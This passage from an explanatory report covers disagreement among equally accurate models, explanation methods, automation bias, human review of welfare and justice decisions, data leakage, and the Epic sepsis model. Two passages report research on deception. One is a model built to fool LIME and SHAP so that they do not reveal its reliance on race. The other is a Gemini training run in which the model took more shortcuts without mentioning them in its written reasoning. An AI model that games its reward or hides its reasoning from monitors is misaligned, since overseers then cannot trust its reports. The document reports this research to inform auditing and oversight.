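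An organisation can average the models' scores, so that no single seed decides the result. If 150 models flag a claimant and 50 don't, the average will usually flag the claimant too. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, compared averaging with other methods on four public datasets, using 25 good models for each. The single model that had done best on held-back cases was about as accurate as the average on three datasets and 2.6 percent more accurate on the fourth. The main benefit of averaging is stability, which requires enough models, because two small groups of models can still have different averages. D'Amour and colleagues add that averaging may not help under stress, because some of the models may fail badly. Averaging can also make a score harder to explain.

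Choosing a model at random for each person gives our claimant a one-in-four chance of avoiding the review. This avoids applying one arbitrary model to everybody, but people often see it as unfair. In Haghighat and colleagues' tests, random selection was also 1 to 4 percent less accurate than averaging.

Another approach changes the models until they agree. Haghighat and colleagues repeatedly took the pairs of models that disagreed most, checked which model did worse on the disputed cases, and moved its predictions towards the recorded answers and the group's average. This cut the rate of disagreement by 91 to almost 100 percent, with little or no loss of accuracy. But the method treats the recorded answers as correct, so if the agency had filed unreviewed claims as correct, the models would converge on that error. The agency would then lose disagreement between models as a useful sign that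 a case was doubtful.

Calibration, which rescales each model's scores to match observed frequencies, is less dependable. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) tested it on nine credit datasets. It reduced disagreement between models when the original scores were poorly calibrated, but could increase disagreement when they were already well calibrated, because small adjustments pushed borderline cases across the decision threshold. Cavus warns that a lender could exploit this by choosing whichever calibration produced the decision the lender wanted for a particular applicant, while overall performance looked unchanged.

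When many models score equally well, an organisation can instead choose the least discriminatory one, meaning the one with the smallest gap between groups. In Singh and Castillo's test, this reduced the largest gap in error rates to 5 percentage points or less, although the starting models already had fairly small gaps on the test data. But a fair result for groups doesn't determine what should happen to a particular person. All 78 rules came from a search for the least discriminatory models, and they still gave conflicting results for 30 percent of people.

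Singh and Castillo therefore propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 rules produces, so that the system flags a person only if every rule does. The table compares this method with the alternatives on people released in 2019. CatBoost is a more complex type of model that an outside audit had recommended to replace RisCanvi.

| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Largest gap between groups in false positive rates |
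|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current RisCanvi | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% | 7.5 points |
| CatBoost | 63.6% | 46.6% | 12.1% | 11.4 points |
| Single scoring rule | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% | 2.5 points |
| Lowest-risk rule | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% | 0.5 points |

The lowest-risk rule also did better than averaging, random choice and a highest-risk rule on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to detecting reoffenders and clearing everyone else. Singh and Castillo defend the rule with the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Prisoners usually can't see how the tool scores them, so they can't argue that an equally valid model would have rated them lower. Under the rule, they get the lowest of the models' ratings without having to make that argument.

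Of the 1,881 people in the test, about 545 reoffended. Compared with a single scoring rule, the lowest-risk rule would wrongly flag about 200 fewer people but reduce public safety by missing about 77 more reoffenders. That is an improvement only if missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Compared with the tool now in use, which flags very few people, the lowest-risk rule would catch about 290 more reoffenders but wrongly flag about 300 more people.

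Some of the improvement may come from flagging fewer people. The training data contained too many reoffenders, which tends to push scores up, and taking the lowest score partly offsets this. Raising the threshold of a single rule might have a similar effect, but Singh and Castillo didn't include that in their comparison. The result also depends on how many models are used, because adding a model can lower a person's lowest score but never raise it. An organisation that adopts the rule should therefore fix the set of models in advance.

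The argument for leniency applies to decisions that punish people. For a programme that offers extra medical care, the same reasoning would support using the highest estimate of a patient's need, because the patient suffers most if the estimate is too low.

Finally, the organisation can refer contested cases to a person, as Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) tested how well this could work in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. In one test, language models judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. The system referred a pair for review if the models' average score was too close to the threshold or their scores changed too much when the input changed slightly. About 40 percent of the wrong answers escaped review with one model, about 25 percent with three, and about 15 percent with all 100. Most of the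 improvement came with the first ten models.

Using more models also sent a larger share of the correct answers to reviewers, and the experiment assumed that reviewers were always right. Staff time may be an even tighter limit. If the benefits agency's models disagreed on 30 percent of its claims, it would have 3,000 contested cases and time to review only 700. It could start with the cases that had the highest conflict ratios, but it would still need a rule for the rest.

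Referral also can't catch mistakes that all the models share. In the Catalan test, 27.8 percent of the people who didn't reoffend were flagged by all 78 rules, and about half of the unanimous flags were wrong. The wrongly flagged people would each have a conflict ratio of zero, so a reviewer who looked only at contested cases would never see theirs.

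## Explaining an output and having a person check it

A claim can be correct even if every good model flags it. To guard against such errors, agencies usually explain the score and have a member of staff check the case.

An explanation describes why the model gave an output, while a check establishes whether the output is right. Suppose the benefits agency trained its model on files that recorded every unreviewed claim as correct. A faithful explanation might attribute a high score to the claimant's district, but the score would reflect only where staff had reviewed claims in the past. A model can also give the right output for a bad reason, as the skin cancer model did when it relied on surgeons' ink marks.

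### Dividing a score between features

Many explanations use Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a payoff fairly among the players in a game. In machine learning, the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee turned the idea into a widely used method called SHAP.

Take a version of the agency's model with only two features, whether the claimant has recently moved and whether their wages are irregular.

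| Claimant | Share of all claims | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 5% |
| Moved only | 10% | 10% |
| Irregular wages only | 10% | 15% |
| Both | 10% | 40% |

The average score is 10 percent, and a claimant who has moved and has irregular wages scores 40 percent. The explanation has to divide the difference of 30 percentage points between these two features. The method reveals them one at a time and fills in the unknown one from the agency's records. A fifth of all claimants have irregular wages, so when only the move is revealed, the expected score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 percent. When only the irregular wages are revealed, it is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 40 = 20 percent.

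The order matters:

- If moving comes first, it adds 6 points (from 10 to 16) and wages add 24 (from 16 to 40).
- If wages come first, they add 10 points (from 10 to 20) and moving adds 20 (from 20 to 40).

The Shapley value is the average over the two orders. Moving gets (6 + 20)/2 = 13 points and irregular wages get (24 + 10)/2 = 17, which add up to 30. For n features, the value of feature i is

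φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the expected score when only those features are known. Amsterdam's model had 15 features, which form 32,768 sets. Software often estimates the values from a sample of sets or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

The calculation treated moving and wages as unrelated, but in the table half of the claimants who moved have irregular wages, compared with a fifth of all claimants. Another version of the method accounts for this by filling in the wages from people who moved. For this model the result changes little, with 13.75 points for moving and 16.25 for wages.

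The choice matters more for a model that does not use moving and gives 5 percent to everyone with regular wages and 30 percent to everyone with irregular ones. The average is still 10 percent. For a claimant who has moved and has irregular wages, the first version attributes the whole 20-point difference from the average to wages. The second attributes 3.75 of those points to moving, because people who have moved are more likely to have irregular wages. The agency might then wrongly tell the claimant that moving had counted against them.

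The first version has a different weakness. It combines values even if they never occur together, so if the features included age and receipt of a state pension, it would run the model on 20-year-olds who receive a state pension. The model was never trained on such cases, and its arbitrary scores for them would affect the explanation of a real claim. An agency that sends out Shapley values should therefore state which version and which comparison cases it used.

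### When explanations disagree or miss the cause

LIME, another explanation method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared LIME, SHAP and several other methods and found that they often disagreed about which features mattered most. Most of the data scientists interviewed for the paper had encountered such disagreements at work and had no principled way to resolve them.

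An explanation can also miss what the model used. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model that classified real defendants in the COMPAS data by race alone. The model could detect the artificial cases that explanation methods generate, and it classified those by an irrelevant feature. LIME then reported the irrelevant feature as the most important one. The deception worked less reliably on SHAP, but it still often succeeded. Because the model was designed to deceive, the study doesn't show how often explanations of ordinary models fail, but it does mean that an auditor can't rule out discrimination in a vendor's model from these explanations alone.

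Explanations can change when an organisation retrains its model, even if the new model is equally accurate. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict what a car would do next in 2,131 recorded traffic scenes. They kept 100 models of one type, whose performance differed by no more than 2 percent, and 32 of another. They compared how the models ranked features such as the distance and movement of nearby objects, and found significant disagreement within and between the two types. They also cite Müller and colleagues, who found that models trained to give identical outputs still had different explanations. A claimant's letter could therefore list different reasons after retraining, even if the score stayed the same.

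### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should avoid the problem by using models that people can read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation that matched a complex model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it matches the model's output in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

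She also argues that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and number of past offences. One of her example models predicts re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. On the Broward County data, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. The Catalan results also support her claim, since a single scoring rule was about as accurate as the more complex CatBoost model.

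The argument is weaker for photographs, sound and free text, because no short list of rules performs well on such raw data. Even with tabular data, a readable model may be slightly worse. If a complex model found 210 overpayments in the agency's 700 reviews and a readable one found 196, the agency would miss 14 more overpayments and do 14 more needless reviews a year with the readable one. That might be acceptable in exchange for a model that claimants can challenge, but the agency can only judge this if it builds both.

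Readable parts can also mislead. The 78 Catalan scoring rules often gave different points for the same fact. A prisoner who reads that drug dependence adds three points learns how that rule works, but not how much drug dependence raises the risk of reoffending. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a readable model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they had asthma. These patients did die less often, but only because hospitals treated them more intensively, so sending them home because of the model's prediction would have been dangerous. Doctors could spot the problem because they could read the model and knew how hospitals treated asthma, but a reader without that knowledge might have trusted the prediction.

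Making a model readable also doesn't ensure that people notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, possibly because the extra detail distracted them.

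### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. It generates this text the same way as any other output, and the text may leave out things that affected the answer, even though it looks like a more natural explanation than a list of points.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, while shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who had judged the model by its reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise a model's written reasoning.

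The result shows that written reasons can be incomplete and that training can make them less complete. It doesn't show how often they are incomplete in ordinary use, or that they are useless. If a language model drafted the agency's reasons for reviewing a claim, staff could treat each stated fact as a lead to check, but they couldn't assume the list was complete.

### How people respond to wrong advice

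Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors: following wrong advice and missing problems that the system didn't flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both among students using a flight simulator in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students without a computer aid noticed 97 percent of certain events, while those with a usually reliable aid noticed only 59 percent of the same events when the aid failed to announce them. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about 65 percent of the time, even though their other instruments were correct.

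Alert fatigue has the opposite effect. People who see too many false alarms stop paying attention and may dismiss the real ones too. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of drug safety warnings in hospital prescribing software and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of them. Many of those overrides were probably justified, which is how doctors get into the habit of dismissing warnings. If the benefits agency's flags were no better than random selection, a caseworker would see nine correct claims for every overpaid one.

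Professional experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

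Training people to use AI may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. The doctors could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, while the others scored 84.9 percent.

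*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, so the evidence is less uniform than these experiments suggest. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who had little reason to take care over tasks such as guessing whether a defendant would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that matched their work, and three similar studies found only weak bias. But the radiologists were also experts on a familiar task, so an agency can't assume that its own specialists will avoid automation bias.

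Staff can also come to follow a model's advice less over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who changed their decisions after the state introduced a risk tool and then gradually returned to their old habits. This might be good or bad, depending on whether the judges or the tool were right when they disagreed.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

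An explanation should help a reviewer notice a bad reason and reject the output, but it can make people more likely to accept wrong advice, perhaps because any explanation makes advice look more credible. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance, but only when using the explanation to check the output was easier than doing the task alone.

Reviewers also have to read the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an online study in which many participants spent little time on the explanations, although the researchers had assumed they would read every one in detail.

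More specialised explanations may do better at specific tasks. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations about a model's fairness in simulated parole decisions and found that they improved fairness. The study measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendation, but agreeing with a correct recommendation isn't a mistake. A better test compares how often people accept wrong advice with and without the explanation.

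Explanations are more useful to the benefits agency when they point to something a caseworker can check. "Irregular wages added 17 points" gives the caseworker nothing to verify. If the explanation says that the employer reported £900 for March while the claimant declared £600, the caseworker can compare the two records and may be able to settle which is right with one phone call.

### What "staff decide" can mean

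Organisations often respond to concerns about a model by saying that a person makes the final decision. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites Green's argument that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms amount to rubber stamps in practice. Whether that criticism is fair depends on what the person reviewing the output can see and change.

A review can add little when it uses the same information as the original decision, as South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows. The grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to about 8 million people. The state automatically checks applications against government databases and bank accounts. The checks use fixed rules, not a trained model, but a model's errors would raise the same problem on appeal.

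In January 2025, the High Court declared much of the system unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). The judge found that the bank check counted every deposit as income and excluded anyone who received more than R624 in a month. *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) points out that the money might have been a loan or belonged to someone else. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable because the state didn't update them regularly. According to one estimate before the court, the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people.

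A rejected applicant could appeal to an independent tribunal within 90 days, but couldn't submit evidence that wasn't in the original application. Someone whose "income" was a loan, for example, couldn't send the tribunal the loan agreement. The people who decided these appeals therefore couldn't see the evidence most likely to reveal a mistake.

*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports campaigners' claims that the databases wrongly excluded people at a rate of 33 percent and that 99 percent of appeals failed. If a third of 1,000 appellants had been wrongly rejected, appeals failing at that rate would correct at most 10 of about 330 errors. These figures come from one side of the case. However, both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, so it is hard to believe that appeals failed because nearly all the first decisions were correct.

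The state had a serious argument for automatic checks because it was paying millions of people from a limited budget, and the Treasury argued that no other method could verify income as reliably. The state conceded that the appeal process was too narrow and offered to widen it. Twala agreed that the grant needed safeguards, but ruled that the state was using these checks to save money by excluding eligible people. He declared both checks and the ban on new evidence invalid. He also objected that the rules gave officials unlimited discretion when the two checks conflicted, so adding an official would not have been enough.

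The Department of Social Development said in *Social Development on Covid-19 Social Relief of Distress grant judgement* that it disagreed with the ruling and would appeal. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. It had not ruled by late November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

Britain is running a live test of a model for Universal Credit reviews. DWP says the model only helps select cases and staff make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK. But if staff review every claim the model selects, the model in effect decides who is reviewed, and staff decide only how each review ends. A review can find that a claimant is receiving too little, according to a Welfare Benefits Unit page, *Targeted Case Review*. It can also cause stress, which IBTimes UK lists among the concerns about the trial, even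 if it finds nothing wrong.

Figures on outcomes would show how much staff correct the model's choices. In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed between legally protected groups. In a reply published by UK Parliament, DWP denied using models for direct fraud referrals and gave no figures. The same questions apply to models that select claims for review.

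The published result for DWP's older model for advance payments covers only the requests that staff rejected. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP reported that over three years agents reviewed and rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had rated as high risk, directly saving less than £5 million. To tell whether those agents were exercising independent judgement, Parliament would also need to know how many high-risk requests they approved and how many rejections were mistakes. Trendall quotes Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, calling on departments to be open about their use of machine learning.

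### What makes a review real

Reviewers need enough time to investigate. If the benefits agency's staff spend two hours on each of their 700 flagged claims, and managers double the number of flagged claims without hiring anyone, each claim will get one hour. A caseworker who can't finish checking a claim will have little to rely on except the score.

They also need information that the model didn't have, such as the claimant's own account or a document from an employer. It helps if they reach a view before they see the model's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this order reduced over-reliance, although people preferred and trusted the designs that didn't require it. If caseworkers know that the model picked every claim on their desks, they can tell that it flagged a claim even when the score is hidden. The agency could mix its 200 randomly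 chosen claims with 500 that the model chose, without marking which are which, so that a claim's presence in the pile would be weaker evidence against the claimant.

Staff must have the authority to overrule the model, and doing so mustn't be harder than agreeing with it. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output, and that they know about automation bias. Formal authority may not be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. If a caseworker has to write a page to clear a flagged claim but can confirm an overpayment with one click, the extra work encourages agreement. The agency could require the same short justification for both.

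The agency should record every case in which staff overrule the model, and have a second team re-examine a random sample of all decisions without seeing the score or the first decision. If 30 percent of 700 flagged claims are overpaid, accurate reviewers would clear 490. If they clear only 350, they must have wrongly found an overpayment in at least 140. The agency should estimate the overpayment rate from the second team's findings, because the first reviewers' decisions may already reflect automation bias. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) argues more broadly that agencies should use pilots and audits to study how fraud examiners use scores, as well as whether the model is accurate.

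Even a good review of flagged claims can't find errors in the unflagged ones, which is another reason to keep the random sample. In a system like South Africa's, where the harmful error is a wrongful refusal, reviewers would need to sample the refusals too.

Finally, claimants need reasons they can contest and an appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision and can accept new evidence. In the two-feature example, the claimant scored 40 percent, but would have scored 10 percent with regular wages or 15 percent without the move. If the agency reviews claims above 20 percent, correcting either fact would have prevented the review, so the letter should mention both. The agency should record how often appeals succeed in each group, but few successful appeals would be weak evidence of good decisions, because many people with a strong case may never appeal.

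## Why test results fail to hold after launch, and how monitoring detects it

Test scores can fail to hold after launch because the test may contain information that won't exist in use, the model may have learned a cue that works only in the training data, or conditions may differ from those in which the agency collected its data. Staff who check one claim at a time can easily miss that a model has got worse, because each mistake looks like a one-off. Amsterdam discovered that its model did worse in live use than in tests only because it ran a pilot and counted the results.

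### Leakage

Leakage gives a model information during testing that it won't have in use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a study that used blood-pressure drugs as a feature for predicting high blood pressure. A prediction would be useful for undiagnosed patients, but they don't take these drugs, so the feature can't help identify them. The invented benefits agency would make the same mistake if its training files included the date of a repayment plan, which staff enter only after they find an overpayment. The model would look almost perfect on old files, but the field would be empty in every new claim.

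Kapoor and Narayanan list eight types of leakage, and most are harder to spot than this one. Builders may have no separate test set, leave the same records in both the training and test sets, or use the test cases when they fill in missing values or choose features. The test set may also contain records older than the training data, records of people who also appear in the training data, or easier cases than the model will face after launch. Even a simple mistake can inflate a model's test score. Suppose a fifth of the test cases also appear in the training data, and the model has memorised their answers. If it gets 80 percent of new cases right, it will score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 80 = 84 percent.

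Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields to see how common leakage was in research. All 22 reported leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. The two researchers also reran studies that used complex models to predict civil wars. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old method.

By May 2024, Princeton University's running list of papers affected by leakage, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields. One review found problems in 156 of 171 law papers, and another in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers. These figures don't give an overall rate, because the reviews aren't a representative sample and most reviewers didn't examine the code, which may contain more errors. They also cover research papers, not products in use. Leakage can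 go undetected despite a lot of scrutiny. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited over 600 times before anyone found the error.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form in which researchers must argue that their model is free of each type of leakage. Readers can check the answers only if they can rerun the analysis. Companies and agencies can also try the model on a small number of live cases, where leaked information is no longer available.

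### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training setting but isn't part of what the model should detect. Unlike leaked information, it may still be present after launch, but it no longer predicts the answer in the same way.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The model's overall AUC was 0.87, which matched published results. A radiologist then looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 for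 patients with drains and 0.77 for those without.

In the test set, 80 percent of the collapsed lungs already had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected cases that no longer needed to be detected. The model did worst on untreated cases, where detection matters most because the condition can be fatal.

A newer model shows a smaller gap. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. This is weak evidence that the problem has gone, because the researchers compared patients with drains only with each other, so a drain couldn't help the model tell who had a collapsed lung. A program had also labelled the drains in X-rays of patients without a collapsed lung, and when the researchers checked five images, they found drains in three that the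 program had marked as drain-free. The model was overconfident in both groups.

D'Amour and colleagues describe several stress tests that can expose a shortcut. Testers can compare subgroups, as the radiologist did, or measure accuracy on data that differ in a known way, such as images from another scanner. They can also change one detail of a case and see whether the output changes, which gives the most direct evidence that the model uses that detail. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model's internal numbers may reveal which hospital took an image even if the model does not use that fact in its prediction. The benefits agency could rerun old claims with only the district changed. If the scores changed, the model would be relying on the district, and staff would have to decide whether that was justified.

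### Three ways in which conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) classifies shifts by which part of the relationship between a case's features and its outcome changes.

When the inputs change, the mix of cases is different, but a given set of facts still implies the same risk. Equipment can change the inputs even when the people stay the same. *The impact of updated imaging software* tested breast cancer models after an update to the ultrasound software that produced their images. Some models still performed well and others didn't.

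When the base rate changes, the outcome becomes more or less common, but cases with the outcome look the same as before. Suppose the agency simplifies its claim form, and overpayments fall from 10 to 5 percent of claims. Its model used to find 210 of 1,000 overpayments and wrongly flag 490 of 9,000 correct claims. With the same error rates it now finds 105 of 500 and wrongly flags about 517 of 9,500. The share of flags that are correct falls from 30 to 17 percent, although the model is exactly as good at telling claims apart. If the agency knows the old base rate p and the new one p′, it can correct each score by adjusting its odds, which are the probability divided by one minus the probability:

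new odds = old odds × [p′/(1 − p′)] / [p/(1 − p)].

A score of 30 percent becomes 17 percent.

The relation between inputs and outcome can change too. The agency's model treats irregular wages as a warning sign. If employers started sending wage records straight to the agency, irregular wages might stop causing overpayments, even if the claimants and their wages stayed the same. No formula can correct the scores for this change, so the agency would have to learn the new relation from new outcomes. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that such changes are common in tables of facts about people, because the tables leave out variables that matter. They are rarer in image recognition, where people label the same picture consistently.

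Real shifts usually combine several types. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 to patients admitted from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that nobody can measure each type of shift exactly from a limited sample, or show from such measures alone which type caused a loss of accuracy.

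### The Epic sepsis model, from 2021 to 2026

The best-documented example of a test score that didn't hold is another sepsis model. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells the record-keeping software that 56 percent of American hospitals and health systems use. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

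In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays. They measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent, yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only 12 percent of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already promptly treated most of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. It identified 183 who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

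University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to Epic identifying sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dating its onset from when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong by its own definition, but considered that definition clinically unhelpful. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses.

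Leakage added to the problem. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital system and recalculated the results using only the scores available at certain times.

| Scores counted | AUC | Cases found | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
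| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5 percent of stays involved sepsis, so an alert issued before treatment began was no better at identifying it than picking a patient at random. In 85 percent of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition. Those orders went into the record, where the model could use them to "predict" sepsis that doctors already suspected. Some of the drop in accuracy before treatment may instead occur because records contain less data of every kind early in a stay.

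Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had first adjusted it to its own past data. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or better than Epic's own figures. It fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis, so the update seems to have removed most of the leakage. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

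The alerts remain a burden, because staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. The score threshold that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or get many more alerts than it expected. The 60 percent figure is also too high, because the test excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count. At Michigan these patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases, so the model caught only about 42 percent of the total there. Doctors could also see the alerts, which may have influenced the treatment orders that the study used to define sepsis, though the recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after launch.

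Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local adjustment at three hospitals around Boston. It had an AUC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged the scores hour by hour, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The first method makes the model look better because it chooses which scores to count after the outcome is known, whereas clinicians have to respond to each alert as it comes.

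### Watching the data and the scores

Hospitals had used the two versions of Epic's model for years before these studies appeared. An organisation that monitors its own model can find problems sooner. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of monitoring and distinguishes checks on a model's inputs from checks on its results.

Data checks are the easiest kind of monitoring to run. They look for missing values, impossible values, changed formats and files that haven't arrived. If an employer began sending monthly wages in a field meant for weekly ones, checking that values fall within their usual range would catch the error the same day.

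Checks for input drift compare the distribution of each feature with an earlier one. A common measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The analyst divides the values into bins, finds the share of cases in each bin then and now, and adds up

PSI = Σ (new − old) × ln(new/old).

Suppose half of the agency's claims used to come from tenants and half from homeowners, and the split is now 60/40. The tenant bin contributes 0.1 × ln(1.2) = 0.018 and the homeowner bin −0.1 × ln(0.8) = 0.022, so the PSI is about 0.04. Analysts often treat values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major change, but these limits are conventions. With ten bins and 100 new claims, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09, even if nothing has changed.

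A large PSI may reflect a harmless change. If the share of claims filed online rises from 50 to 80 percent, the PSI is 0.42, but the model will work as well as before if filing method is unrelated to overpayments. It is more dangerous when the PSI misses a real failure. When employers start reporting wages directly, the mix of claims stays the same, so the PSI is zero for every feature even though the model's main warning sign stops working. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* similarly found that, in hospital data, changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests registered as shifts, while an upgrade to a more sensitive heart test didn't.

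Checks for output drift apply the same comparison to the scores and can catch changes that a feature-by-feature check misses. In the two-feature model described earlier, 20 percent of claimants had moved, 20 percent had irregular wages, and the 10 percent in both groups scored 40 percent. If the overlap shrank to 4 percent while both totals stayed at 20 percent, the PSI would be zero for each feature but about 0.12 for the scores. Like feature checks, output checks cannot detect a changed relation between inputs and outcome, because the same inputs still produce the same scores.

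### Waiting for outcomes

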